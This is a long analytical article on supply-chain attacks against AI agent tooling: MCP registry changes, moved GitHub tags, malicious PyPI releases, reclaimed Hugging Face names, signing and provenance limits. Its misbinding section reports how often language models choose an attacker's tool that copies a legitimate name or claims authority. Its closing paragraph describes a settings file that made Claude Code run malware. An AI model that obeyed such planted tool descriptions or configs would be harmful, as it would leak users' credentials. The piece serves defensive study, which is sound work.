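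The same attacker also published two packages on PyPI, the main catalogue of Python software. Defenders caught one in under two hours and the other within an hour, but the skills lasted 22 days after they turned harmful. Over the years, package catalogues have attracted people and programs that scan new releases for malicious code, and malicious instructions written for an agent are harder for these programs to recognise.

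In research that went beyond the Paperclip clones, Zenity (2026) reported dozens of malicious skills in public directories, including one that gained more than 250,000 installs over several months before anyone detected it. Another removed Claude's own skill for creating skills and quietly took its place.

### How often registered servers change

A few attacks can show that approvals fail, but not how often the content behind an approved name changes. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, measured this across the official MCP registry, a public list where publishers describe their servers and give the package or web address where clients can find them. The census covered all 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records in the registry as of August 2026, with the oldest record dating from September 2025.

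Of these servers, 8,900 had published more than one version. Kraishan compared each version's description, packages and web addresses with those of the version before it. At least one of these had changed for 4,547 servers, or 51.1% of the 8,900. That is 21% of the whole registry, since most servers had published only one version and had nothing to compare.

The commonest changes were these, and a server can appear in more than one row:

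| What changed between versions | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Description rewritten | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Package added | 991 | 11.1% |
| Web address added | 924 | 10.4% |
| Package removed | 840 | 9.4% |
| Web address removed | 586 | 6.6% |
| Web address moved to a different host | 370 | 4.2% |

Kraishan calls a change silent when the identifiers stay the same but the meaning or destination changes, and finds at least one such change in 40.6% of the servers. This figure is less alarming than it sounds, because every rewritten description counts as silent, even one that only corrects a spelling mistake, and about nine in ten of the silently changed servers had a rewritten description.

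The 370 servers that moved to a different host are closer to the danger, because their registry names stayed the same while the addresses behind them led to different machines. The protocol had no way to notify people who had already installed these servers. Kraishan thinks most of the moves were surely routine, such as a company changing its hosting provider. However, neither the registry nor the client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

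Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days, meaning the same day. The registry's dates show when a publisher released a version, not when anybody installed it, so they don't justify Kraishan's conclusion that a typical review at installation describes a server that has already changed. Publishers may have made many of these quick changes to correct a first upload before they had any users.

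Kraishan also scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for eight kinds of weakness. Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious finding. In a hand-checked sample, only 56% of the scanner's findings were real. Kraishan suggests that careless maintenance may explain both the changes and the weaknesses.

The scanner found no overt tool poisoning in any of the 14,353 servers. This is good evidence that the crude attacks seen in demonstrations are rare in the registry, but it is weaker than it would be if every server had been fully checked. The scanner could look for poisoned descriptions only where it had extracted tool definitions from the code, which it did for 4,238 of 13,051 repositories. It could not recognise disguised instructions, and none of its eight categories covers an email tool that adds a hidden recipient, as `postmark-mcp` did.

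### The tools themselves

The registry does not record tool definitions, so none of the 72,606 version records contains the text that a model reads when it chooses a tool. The description that Kraishan compared is a short summary of the server, so a publisher could rewrite every tool without any change appearing in the census.

*MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents cope with changing MCP servers, found that publishers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1% in the latest versions of the servers it examined. For servers published on npm, the main changes were rewritten tool descriptions and new tools. These changes affect a model most, and they seem to be a normal part of maintaining a server.

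Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, describes a more stable registry. Bharti tracked it for 89 days, from April 30 to July 28, 2026, and stored SHA-256 digests of each server's record and of its description. Of the servers present at the start of a 30-day period, 11.9% had some change in their record by the end, and 3.3% had a changed description. Three-quarters of the servers observed at least ten times never changed, while the 5% that changed most often accounted for 61% of all changes.

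The two studies agree more closely than their headline figures suggest. Kraishan found that 51.1% of servers with several versions changed at some point in their recorded history. Bharti's 11.9% covers only a month and includes servers that never published a second version. Bharti's figure is more useful for judging how soon a saved approval may be out of date.

### What this means for an approval given once

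If a user approved a typical registered server 30 days ago, there is about a 12% chance that its record has changed since, even if its name is still the same.

Most users of agents connect more than one server. For ten typical servers that change independently of each other, the chance that at least one record has changed within 30 days is:

`1 − (1 − 0.119)^10 ≈ 0.72`

The same calculation for descriptions gives about 29%. These figures leave out changes to the tools' definitions and code, so they probably understate how often something the user relied on has changed. They also don't separate harmful changes from harmless ones. Nearly all the changes will have been harmless, so a user who had to approve each one might soon stop reading them.

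Bharti found that an auditor who tried to save effort by rechecking only the 5% of servers with the most past changes would have caught only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next. Few servers had any history of changed descriptions, and about half of the new changes came from servers that had only just joined the registry. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its digest changes and occasionally checking the whole registry.

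Reviewing everything on a fixed schedule works little better against an attacker, who can choose when to make the switch. Invariant Labs' server changed its description on its second launch, and the Paperclip clones turned harmful within a week of being listed. A user who approved `postmark-mcp` on its first day and planned to review it again after a month would have been too late. OSV listed the package as malicious on September 26, 11 days after the first upload, when the harmful version had already been out for nine days.

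## How the same label comes to deliver different code

The publisher of `postmark-mcp` brought in harmful code by releasing a new version. That is one of four routes by which an approved label can come to deliver code that nobody has reviewed:

- Somebody moves an existing pointer, such as a version tag, to different code.
- Somebody publishes a new release under a trusted name, and a loose version rule accepts it.
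- A name's owner gives it up, and somebody else registers it.
- Two providers offer the same name at once, and a request meant for one goes to the other.

A defence that closes one of these routes may do nothing about the rest.

### Moving a version tag

Most software projects keep their source code in Git, which records a project's history as a series of snapshots called commits. Git identifies each commit by a hash, normally 40 hexadecimal digits long. It computes the hash from the files, the author, the dates, the message and the previous commit's hash, so a change to any of these produces a different hash.

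Commit hashes, which are a kind of content hash, are hard to remember, so developers also give important commits a tag, such as `0.34.0`. A tag is only a label with a commit's hash stored next to it, even when it looks like a version number. Anyone with enough access to the project can store a different hash there, and the tag then leads to a different commit. Developers call it a force-push when someone overwrites the project's shared copy this way.

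GitHub, which hosts many of these projects, can run tasks automatically whenever a project changes. Developers assemble the tasks from ready-made steps, called actions, that other people publish. One line in a settings file adds a step:

`uses: aquasecurity/trivy-action@0.34.0`

This line adds trivy-action, which uses a program called Trivy to scan a project for known security holes. The part after the @ is a tag. Each time the task runs, GitHub looks up the tag and runs the commit it points to. A developer may have read all the code behind `0.34.0` before adding the line, but the line records only the tag.

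On March 19, 2026, an attacker used stolen credentials to move nearly all of trivy-action's tags to malicious commits. Aqua Security, the company that maintains Trivy, describes the method in a series of updates titled *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). For each tag, the attacker started from the project's latest code and replaced one file. The attacker then gave the new commit the same author, dates and message as the commit the tag had pointed to, so that anyone who looked at the history would find a familiar entry from 2021 or 2022.

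The replacement file had 204 lines. Roughly the first half collected passwords, cloud credentials and access keys and sent them to the attacker. The rest ran the ordinary Trivy scan, so users got the results they expected.

Unlike the original commits, the forged ones weren't signed by GitHub. Each also had an impossible date, years before that of the commit it was based on. But GitHub doesn't check for either problem when it runs an action, and few people reread the history of a step that is working.

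Published counts of the moved tags differ. The best source is Aqua's formal advisory, listed as GitHub's *GHSA-69FQ-XP46-6X23* (2026), because Aqua owns the repository and had its audit log. It gives 76 of 77, as does OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), last modified on October 28. Aqua's updates give 76 of 77 in the timeline and the summary, but mention 75 in a later addition about the attacker's technique. The security firm Snyk wrote that the attacker had moved 75 of 76.

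According to the advisory, the exposure lasted about 12 hours, from about 17:43 UTC on March 19 to about 05:40 the next morning. Aqua reported in its updates that the team had contained the attack by 20:38 on the first evening. A user checking whether a particular run was safe should go by the longer period.

### The tag that survived

The tag that stayed in place was `0.35.0`. GitHub lets a project make its releases immutable, so that publishing a release locks its tag to its commit. Aqua enabled this setting on March 4, before it published 0.35.0, and according to the advisory, the setting protected that tag. The older tags did not have this protection.

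In one place in its updates, Aqua also attributes the survival of `0.35.0` to the lock. In another, it says the tag already pointed to the commit that the attacker was using as a base, and moving it might have drawn attention to the newest release. Both explanations may be true. Since only one tag was locked and the attacker had a reason to leave it alone, its survival is weak evidence that the lock works under attack.

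Making tags immutable can also help an attacker. GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge beside each of the moved tags, and Aqua Security suspects that the attacker deliberately published immutable releases after moving them. When Aqua deleted the tags, GitHub did not allow anyone to reuse their names, so Aqua had to publish the original commits under new names, such as `v0.34.0` in place of `0.34.0`, and anyone using an old tag had to edit their settings. The badge means only that a tag will not move in the future, so the tag may already point to a different commit from the one a user reviewed.

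Users who had pinned trivy-action to a commit hash instead of a tag were safe, unless the commit was from before April 9, 2025. Until that date, trivy-action called another of Aqua's actions, setup-trivy, by a tag, and the attacker had also moved all seven of setup-trivy's tags. Users who had pinned one of these older commits ran the trivy-action code they had chosen, but that code fetched the malicious setup-trivy.

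An attacker had used the same method a year earlier, in March 2025, against `tj-actions/changed-files`, an action that more than 23,000 projects used. The attacker moved the action's tags to a malicious commit that printed the projects' secrets in their logs. All the tags pointed to the same commit, which looks suspicious to anyone who compares two of them, whereas the Trivy attacker made a separate commit for each tag.

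### A new release under a trusted name

During the same attack, the attacker released a new version of Trivy itself, 0.69.4, which reached people who had asked for the latest release. This method works even on registries that don't let publishers replace a published version, such as PyPI and npm, because someone who steals a publisher's credentials can still add a new one.

That happened on November 17, 2026, to `agent-framework`, Microsoft's package for building AI agents. According to *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), a report for the security firm Wiz, Microsoft had published version 1.26.0 five days earlier. Malicious versions 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 appeared at 20:35 and 21:08 UTC. By about 21:30, PyPI no longer offered either.

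Whether a new release reaches a user depends on the rule that the user, or the author of some program the user installs, has written for the package. Suppose four people made a fresh installation at 21:15 that evening:

| Rule | Meaning | Version installed at 21:15 |
|---|---|---|
| `agent-framework` | any version | 1.26.2 (malicious) |
| `agent-framework>=1.26.0` | 1.26.0 or anything later | 1.26.2 (malicious) |
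| `agent-framework~=1.26.0` | 1.26.0 or a later bug fix to 1.26 | 1.26.2 (malicious) |
| `agent-framework==1.26.0` | this version only | 1.26.0 (safe) |

The `~=` rule uses version numbers to exclude releases with major changes. The attacker chooses the new release's number, so they can label it as a bug fix and the rule will accept it.

Both malicious versions added a small file that Python reads every time it starts. The code it triggered collected credentials, especially for Microsoft's Azure cloud, even if the user never ran `agent-framework`. Version 1.26.2 used different file names from 1.26.1, so a search for traces of the earlier version would have missed it. Someone who quickly blocked only 1.26.1 would have received 1.26.2.

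There were signs that 1.26.1 had not come from Microsoft's usual process. The project's GitHub repository had no tag for it, and the main branch did not contain the malicious code. Microsoft normally publishes each version in ready-to-install and source-code forms, along with a companion package with the same version number. The attacker uploaded only the ready-to-install form, which still required version 1.26.0 of the companion. Read infers that somebody may have built the release elsewhere and uploaded it directly to PyPI, though the cause was still unconfirmed that day. Python's installer, pip, compares names and version numbers with the rule and doesn't check for signs like these.

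People download `agent-framework` about 41,000 times a week. At an even rate, that would be about 220 downloads in the 55 minutes before PyPI stopped offering the malicious versions. The attacker collected the stolen data through a free web service that captured at most 50 requests, but any of these may have contained working credentials.

### Two accounts approve a release

LiteLLM, a more popular package, lets a program use many companies' AI models through one interface. Its malicious version, 1.107.0, was on PyPI for about an hour and three-quarters on October 21, 2026. Users downloaded it about 49,000 times, according to a Wiz figure quoted in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a Korean summary of the project's incident report, explains that the PyPI users at risk were those who installed LiteLLM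 during that time without specifying an exact version.

LiteLLM is also available through Docker, a system that packages a program with everything it needs to run. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that the Docker tags `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable` all led to the malicious release for a time. Even users who had chosen `main-stable` got the new code.

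The attacker got this release through an approval process. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), the company's account, traces the attack to a key that the company had accidentally published in May and failed to revoke. The attacker used the key to obtain the GitHub token of the organisation's owner, and then tokens belonging to two engineers.

Normally, one engineer starts a LiteLLM release, and a special account tied to a device in the office approves it. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed the rule so that one engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker changed the release process to take its code from a malicious repository, then started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. The process required two accounts but could not detect that one person was using both. The stricter rule might not have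 helped, since the owner's token would have let the attacker remove it.

This was LiteLLM's second compromise of the year. The first, in March, resulted from the attack on Trivy. According to PyPI's security team, cited in the Korean summary, attackers stole a token through LiteLLM's use of Trivy and used it to upload malicious versions of LiteLLM.

### Why a ban on overwriting protects so few people

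PyPI's rule against replacing files held during both attacks. Nobody altered `agent-framework` 1.26.0 or LiteLLM 1.106.2, and people who had asked for exactly those versions continued to get the same code. For people with looser rules, the ban made no difference. An installer picks its version roughly like this:

`installed(t) = newest version in (allowed ∩ published(t))`

Here "allowed" is the set of versions that the user's rule accepts, and "published(t)" is the set that the registry offers at time t. The ban keeps each version's content fixed, but whoever controls the publisher's account can add versions to the published set. If the user's rule allows later versions, each addition can change the result.

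Naming an exact version would therefore have been enough on PyPI, but it was not enough on GitHub. A developer who wrote `trivy-action@0.34.0` still received malicious code because that number was a tag, and the attacker could move it.

Setting an exact version for one package does not fix the versions of the packages it depends on, each of which has its own version rule. Many installers can therefore write a lock file, which lists an exact version for every package in the installation. A lock file made at 21:15 on November 17, for example, would have locked in the malicious version.

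### A name that changes owner

A label can also start to deliver different code because its owner has left. Hugging Face is a public site for sharing AI models. It identifies a model by an account name and a model name, as in the invented example `weatherlab/forecast`, and programs download the model by that combined name.

In 2025, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, reported that anyone could register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account. Suppose the owners of the `weatherlab` account, which hosts a model called `forecast`, delete it. A stranger can then register `weatherlab` and upload anything under the name `forecast`. Programs written for the original model will download the stranger's version.

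Transferring a model to a new owner carries a similar risk. If `weatherlab` gives its `forecast` model to another account, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name so that existing programs continue to work. If the `weatherlab` account later disappears, a stranger can register the name and create a new `forecast` there. The stranger's model then replaces the redirect, and programs that still use the old name start to receive it.

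Some file formats for models can contain code that runs when a program loads the file. Unit 42's researchers used this to test the model catalogues of Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, which offered Hugging Face models under their usual names. Some of the listed models came from authors who had deleted their accounts, so the researchers registered those account names and uploaded their own models under them. When they deployed these models through the catalogues, they gained access to the machines that ran them. Google responded by scanning every day for models whose authors' accounts no longer existed.

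This attack doesn't require stealing a password or breaking into a server. The attacker owns the `weatherlab` account, so their model would pass a check that `weatherlab` had published it. The original authors may never find out, because they no longer have an account to watch.

A site can solve the problem by giving every account a permanent number that it never reuses for another account. The old `weatherlab` and the new one then share a name but have different numbers. This helps only if the program records the number at approval and compares it later. Hugging Face stores models in Git repositories, so a commit hash also works. A request for the old commit either fails or returns the original files.

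Other labels, such as web domains and repository names, can pass to strangers in the same way. A domain expires when its owner stops paying for it, and some registries use a repository's name to decide who may upload a package.

### Two providers with one name

An AI agent may run the wrong code even if nobody has changed anything since the user approved a tool, because two connected servers may offer tools with the same name. *When Tool Names Are Not Identities* (Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani, 2026) measures how often a language model then picks the wrong one, which it calls tool-provider misbinding.

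In their experiment, a legitimate server offered a tool called `data_fetch_and_store`, which fetches a dataset and saves it to a chosen destination. The attacker had not broken into the application, the model or the legitimate server. They merely ran a second server, connected to the same application, with one tool whose definition they could write as they liked. The researchers varied three parts of that definition:

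- The name was either unrelated to the task or identical to the legitimate tool's.
- The description was unrelated, copied word for word, or rewritten to add claims of authority, such as that the tool was officially verified.
- The arguments either suited the task, so that the tool accepted a dataset and a destination, or did not.

This 2 × 3 × 2 design gives twelve conditions. The researchers wrote ten versions of the same request and ran each version five times per condition on each of five models, for 3,000 trials. Five versions stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider.

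Each trial could end in four ways. The model chose the attacker's tool (A), chose the legitimate tool (L), asked for clarification or declined to pick a provider (C), or failed to run any tool (F). The main measure is the attack rate:

`attack rate = A / (A + L + C + F)`

No trial ended in failure. The table shows the attack rate as a percentage. For Claude and Gemini, it also shows the percentage of trials in which the model asked for clarification. The other three models never asked.

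| Name | Description | Arguments suit the task | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.7 Max | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Sonnet 5 (attack / asked) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (attack / asked) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Unrelated | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Unrelated | Unrelated | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Unrelated | Copied | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Unrelated | Copied | Yes | 0 | 0 | 22 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
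| Unrelated | Claims authority | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Unrelated | Claims authority | Yes | 4 | 20 | 50 | 0 / 22 | 42 / 56 |
| Identical | Unrelated | No | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 20 |
| Identical | Unrelated | Yes | 12 | 40 | 28 | 0 / 22 | 60 / 22 |
| Identical | Copied | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 / 22 | 0 / 46 |
| Identical | Copied | Yes | 100 | 100 | 100 | 6 / 94 | 84 / 16 |
| Identical | Claims authority | No | 4 | 18 | 56 | 0 / 24 | 2 / 52 |
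| Identical | Claims authority | Yes | 96 | 100 | 100 | 26 / 74 | 70 / 30 |

The models chose the attacker's tool in only one of 250 trials when it had the right name but the wrong description and arguments. The arguments made the largest difference. With the name and description both copied, the average attack rate rose from 0% to 78% once the tool also accepted a dataset and a destination. The model has to pass those two values, so a tool that doesn't accept them is a poor choice whatever its name.

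An attacker doesn't need the same name either. A tool with an unrelated name, suitable arguments and a description that claimed authority received half of DeepSeek's calls and 42% of Gemini's. When Anbiaee and colleagues repeated this condition with five different unrelated names, GPT-5.4's average rose from 4% to 25%, though one name received no calls and another received many. An application that only rejected duplicate names would block the most effective attacks but not this one.

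When the attacker's tool copied the legitimate tool's name and description and accepted suitable arguments, the three models chose it in all 250 trials, even though half of the requests stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider. A model with nothing else to go on should choose each of two nearly identical tools about half the time. The order in which the application lists the tools might explain the difference, or the way it routes a call when two servers share a name. The experiment did not vary either, so the 100% rate may partly reflect the application that the researchers built rather than the models.

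Adding more malicious tools had mixed effects. When the tools had an unrelated description and suitable arguments, using ten instead of one, all with the same or similar names, raised Qwen's attack rate from 40% to 100%. DeepSeek's fell from 28% to 0%, for no obvious reason.

The rates come from one simple task and may not carry over to others. With 50 trials per cell, an observed rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 were more than a year old when the study appeared, so newer models may do better.

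### Why a request for clarification is not a binding

Claude Sonnet 5 often asked the user which provider to use instead of choosing one. That is better than calling the attacker's tool, and Anbiaee and colleagues do not count it as a successful attack. But asking leaves the application with no record of which provider should handle the task.

The user has to answer from what is on the screen, which may be just two identical tool names and the names the two servers gave themselves. An attacker can choose a convincing server name as easily as a convincing tool name. Even a correct answer is recorded only in that conversation, so in a new one the model has to choose between the same two tools again.

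The protection also depends on the model noticing the ambiguity every time. When the attacker's tool had the same name, suitable arguments and a description claiming authority, Claude asked in 74% of trials and chose the attacker's tool in the other 26%. If a user made the same request in five separate conversations, and each had an independent 26% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one call to the attacker would be:

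`1 − 0.74^5 ≈ 0.78`

The researchers also measured consistency, the share of consecutive repeats of a request in which the model picked the same tool from the same provider. If the model asked for clarification, that counted as inconsistent because it selected no provider. With a copied name and description and suitable arguments, Claude scored 0. GPT-5.4, Qwen and DeepSeek scored 1 because they chose the attacker every time. An application that monitored only for unusual changes in an agent's behaviour would not have flagged these three models.

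The application would enforce a real binding rather than leave it to the model's judgement. It would store each tool with a verified identity for its provider and refuse calls to any other provider. Anbiaee and colleagues suggest several ways to build this, including signed tool lists and tool identifiers that contain the provider, but did not test them in their experiment. The user or an administrator would also have to specify which provider should handle which kind of request. Both servers in the experiment were already connected, so the application could not have determined which one the user meant just from knowing who ran each.

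### Which remedy stops which route

The table compares four remedies. An immutable tag is a tag the host has locked to a commit, and an exact version is a rule such as `==1.26.0`. A permanent identifier is an account number that a site never reassigns to another account. A provider-bound name is a tool name that the application stores and checks together with a verified provider.

The two remedies that identify a provider don't protect against moved tags or new releases, because in those cases the new code comes from the right account, even if a thief is using it. Requiring an exact version blocks new releases, but it also blocks the publisher's security fixes until somebody changes the rule.

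| Remedy | Moved tag | New release | Name with a new owner | Two providers with one name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immutable tags | Yes, if the lock came before the attack | No, a new release has a new tag | Only if the host never reissues a locked tag | No |
| Exact versions | Only if nobody can replace a published version | Yes | Only if the registry never reissues a version number | No, both can use the same number |
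| Permanent identifiers | No | No | Yes, if the program compares them | Only if the application checks them before each call |
| Provider-bound names | No | No | Only if the provider's identity is permanent | Yes, if the application also knows which provider the user wants |

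## Signatures and provenance: proof of who published, not of what is safe

An attacker who redirects a tool's name to their own server can't sign the replacement with the publisher's private key unless they have stolen the key. Windows and macOS check signatures on programs for this reason, and many organisations have a standing rule that allows anything signed by certain publishers.

### How code signing works

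On Windows, signing and checking a program takes four steps:

1. The publisher's software hashes the program file, leaving out the few parts that signing itself will change, and signs the digest.
2. It attaches the signature and the publisher's certificate to the file. Usually an independent service also signs a statement of the time.
3. The user's machine checks the signature and the certificate.
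4. The machine checks whether the certificate authority has revoked the certificate, which means cancelling it early, for example because somebody stole the key.

The signature does cover the content, so step 3 fails if anyone has changed the program since. But a rule that says "run anything from this publisher" makes two comparisons:

`allowed = (signature matches this file) and (signer is on the list)`

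The publisher supplies both the file and the signature, so any file the publisher signs will pass the signature check. The approval list contains only the signer's identity, which stays the same from one version to the next. Neither check compares the new file with the one the reviewer approved. A pass is therefore strong evidence that nobody without the signing key has changed the program, but it doesn't show whether someone with the key has.

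### Stuxnet and SolarWinds

Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged uranium-enrichment equipment in Iran, installed drivers that had valid signatures from Realtek, a Taiwanese chip maker. Drivers are programs that run with the operating system's own privileges. The attackers had obtained Realtek's private key, but how is not publicly known.

Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011) date the Stuxnet signatures and revocations in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, a report for the security firm Symantec. The attackers signed a driver with Realtek's key on January 25, 2010. The certificate authority revoked Realtek's certificate on July 16, nearly six months later. The next day, researchers at another firm identified a Stuxnet driver signed with the key of JMicron, another Taiwanese company, and the authority had to revoke that certificate too.

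The attackers who put a backdoor in SolarWinds' Orion, a program for monitoring computer networks, did not need to steal a signing key. They put a small program on the company's build server, the machine that turns source code into the finished product. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* (2021) describes how this program waited for an Orion build to start, replaced one source file with a version containing the backdoor, and restored the original when the build finished. Before replacing the file, it checked the original's hash so that the swap would not cause an error that a developer might notice.

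SolarWinds then signed the result as usual. It released the affected updates in the spring of 2020, and fewer than 18,000 customers installed them. The security firm FireEye made the backdoor public in December. All that time the signature was genuine, and developers who looked at the stored source code would have found nothing wrong.

A customer who had pinned an earlier version's digest would have avoided the backdoor until they approved the update. Reviewing the update first would have helped only if the reviewer had found code that thousands of organisations missed for months.

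### Signed malware in general

In *Certified Malware*, Kim, Kwon and Dumitraș (2017) looked for less famous cases and identified 325 signed malware samples, 189 of which had valid signatures. The valid signatures came from 111 certificates, and authorities had revoked only 27 of these. In 88.8% of the malware families, every sample used the same certificate, which suggests the malware's authors controlled the certificates themselves.

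The other 136 samples had malformed signatures. An attacker can copy the signature from a legitimate program onto a malicious one. The digests don't match, but when the researchers did this with known ransomware, more than 30 antivirus products failed to check the signature properly. This was a fault in those products rather than in signing. The researchers had searched for certificates likely to be abused, so we can't tell from their figures what share of all malware is signed.

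Certificate authorities have since tightened their rules. Since June 2023, publishers have had to keep new code-signing keys in hardware that prevents copying. Since March 2026, new certificates have been valid for at most 460 days, down from 39 months. These rules make a theft like Realtek's harder, but they would have made no difference to SolarWinds, because the company itself requested the signature. Malware on a publisher's machine may also still be able to use the hardware to sign files.

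### The case for trusting a publisher

Someone who accepts all this may still prefer signatures to a list of hashes, for three good reasons.

A signature lets a publisher deliver a security fix without waiting for each user to review it. Most updates come from honest publishers, and attackers study fixes to find the flaws in the old version, so users who wait are exposed to those flaws. An organisation that trusts a careful vendor may well be safer installing its updates immediately than reviewing them slowly and badly.

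Signatures also help with attribution. A signature identifies the key that made it, and the certificate links that key to a company. Investigators can contact the company and look for other files signed with the same key, which they can't do with only an unsigned file's digest.

Revoking a certificate can block everything signed with its stolen key, including files that nobody has discovered yet. A list of known bad hashes blocks only the files on it, and an attacker can change one byte to produce a file that isn't on the list.

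Revocation is hard to get right. Windows normally accepts a signature after its certificate has expired if the timestamp shows that the publisher signed before it expired. When a key is stolen, the certificate authority therefore has to choose a date from which signatures no longer count. Some malware stays valid if the date is too late, and the publisher's legitimate programs stop working if it is too early. Some software also accepts signatures when it can't reach the authority to check for revocation.

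### The Update Framework

A signature check normally accepts a publisher's old versions as readily as new ones. In a rollback attack, someone who controls a download server exploits this by offering an old release with a known security hole, which requires no signing key. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson, Cappos and colleagues, 2010) addressed both this attack and the theft of a single key. Its design became The Update Framework (TUF), which divides the signing between four roles, each of which signs a small file with its own keys.

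| Role | What its file lists | What a thief could do with this role's keys alone |
|---|---|---|
| Root | the keys for every role | replace all the other keys |
| Targets | the digest and length of every available program | nothing, until the other files refer to the new list |
| Snapshot | the current version number of the targets file | nothing, until the timestamp file refers to it |
| Timestamp | the current snapshot | keep users from learning about new releases |

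The user's updater downloads the timestamp file, follows it to the snapshot and then to the targets file, and checks the program against the digest listed there. It records the version number of each file and rejects any with a lower one, which blocks rollback. The files also expire, the timestamp soonest, which limits how long an attacker can keep passing off an old copy as current. The timestamp and snapshot keys have to be online because the server uses them often, but the root and targets keys can stay offline.

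A role can also require several signatures. If each of three keys had an independent 5% chance of being stolen, and a release needed signatures from any two, a thief's chance of having enough keys would be:

`3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007`

That is under 1%, compared with 5% for a single key. But the improvement depends on the thefts being independent. In the LiteLLM attack, one leaked key led to both accounts the release needed.

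TUF would not have stopped the SolarWinds backdoor either. SolarWinds believed it was releasing an ordinary update, so its staff would have signed the new targets file with as many keys as the rules required.

### Trusted publishing and provenance

Package registries used to identify publishers mainly by tokens, long passwords that worked until somebody cancelled them. Developers sometimes leaked these tokens, or attackers stole them. In July 2025, npm introduced an alternative called trusted publishing, which PyPI also offers.

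According to npm's documentation, a maintainer using GitHub enters the names of an account, a repository and a workflow file, which lists the steps for building and publishing the package. When the workflow runs, GitHub issues a signed identity token identifying the repository and workflow. The registry compares the token with the maintainer's settings and, if they match, gives the workflow a credential that expires within minutes. This credential replaces a long-lived password that the maintainer could lose.

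For public packages from public repositories on GitHub or GitLab, npm also automatically publishes provenance, a signed record of the repository, commit and workflow behind the package. This can expose an impostor who copies a package and uploads it from elsewhere, since the impostor can't produce a record naming the original repository. If Postmark had published its own email server this way, a user who knew to look could have noticed that `postmark-mcp` lacked the right provenance.

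The documentation promises that these tokens "cannot be extracted or reused". On May 11, 2026, an attacker extracted one from TanStack, a popular group of JavaScript libraries. SLSA (2026), a project that defines levels of assurance for software builds, describes the attack in three stages:

- The attacker proposed a change to the project. A badly configured workflow ran the proposed code with the project's own privileges before anyone had accepted it.
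- That code planted malicious files in a cache, a store of files that the project's workflows share to save time. The genuine release workflow later loaded them.
- The malicious files read the identity token from the build machine's memory and used it to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages.

The provenance correctly named TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch, because the attacker's code had run inside all three. A user who checked all of these fields would have accepted the package.

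SLSA argues that a better build platform would have prevented the attack. npm's provenance meets level 2 of its scheme, which requires a hosted build service and signed records. Level 3 also requires the platform to stop builds from tampering with each other's caches or reaching the signing secrets. That defence is fair, because the attack depended on both weaknesses. But level 3 would not catch harmful source code that a maintainer had accepted, and SLSA acknowledges that its levels don't cover the workflow setting that let the attacker in.

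There was also a warning sign outside the provenance. Both runs that published malicious packages had failed because the project's own tests detected a problem. SLSA estimates that an alert for packages published from failed runs would have revealed the attack within minutes, but the usual checking tools don't look at whether a run succeeded.

### The Red Hat packages

Three weeks later, on June 1, 2026, an attacker published malicious versions of 32 packages belonging to the software company Red Hat, according to *Attackers Hijack Red Hat npm Scope to Steal Cloud Secrets* (Mascellino, 2026). Installing any of them ran a worm that stole passwords and access keys.

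Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) attributes the attack to a compromised GitHub account. The attacker didn't need a flaw in Red Hat's build process. Boost Security Labs' *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) gives the most detailed explanation of what happened next. A Git project can have many branches, which are parallel lines of work. Red Hat required review for changes to its main branch. The attacker created new branches instead and put a counterfeit workflow on each, with the same filename as the real one. The workflow started as soon as it arrived, requested an identity token and published the packages. The nine branches that the researchers timed existed for 1 to 73 seconds before the attacker deleted them.

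The provenance for one malicious package, `@redhat-cloud-services/types` version 3.6.1, recorded all this correctly. The table compares it with what npm checked.

| Field | Value in the provenance | Did npm compare it? |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | `RedHatInsights/frontend-components`, the genuine one | Yes |
| Workflow filename | `ci.yaml`, the expected name | Yes |
| Workflow content | identified by commit `8bf05125`, the attacker's | No |
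| Branch | `oidc-61fff775`, which existed for about a second | No |

The filename in the settings is a label in the sense used here. It identified a reviewed workflow, but the attacker used the same filename for different content. A user who required provenance from Red Hat's repository would have accepted the package, while one who also required that provenance to show the main branch would have rejected it.

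A maintainer can choose to restrict publishing to certain branches by setting up a GitHub environment (a named set of deployment rules) and entering its name in npm's settings. Boost Security Labs infers from the attack's success that Red Hat had not done this for these packages, but it had not seen the settings.

How the attacker got into the account is also unconfirmed, though Boost Security Labs suspects malware on a developer's computer. Other attackers have approached maintainers directly. Adventures in Nodeland, a Node.js maintainer's blog, describes an attempt to get the maintainers of several very popular packages to install fake "review software".

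Later that day, the same account added files to other branches of Red Hat's projects. One was a settings file that made Claude Code run a malicious program whenever a developer opened a session in the project. This attack did not involve npm, so removing the bad packages did not stop it, and no check of a package's signature or provenance would have detected it.

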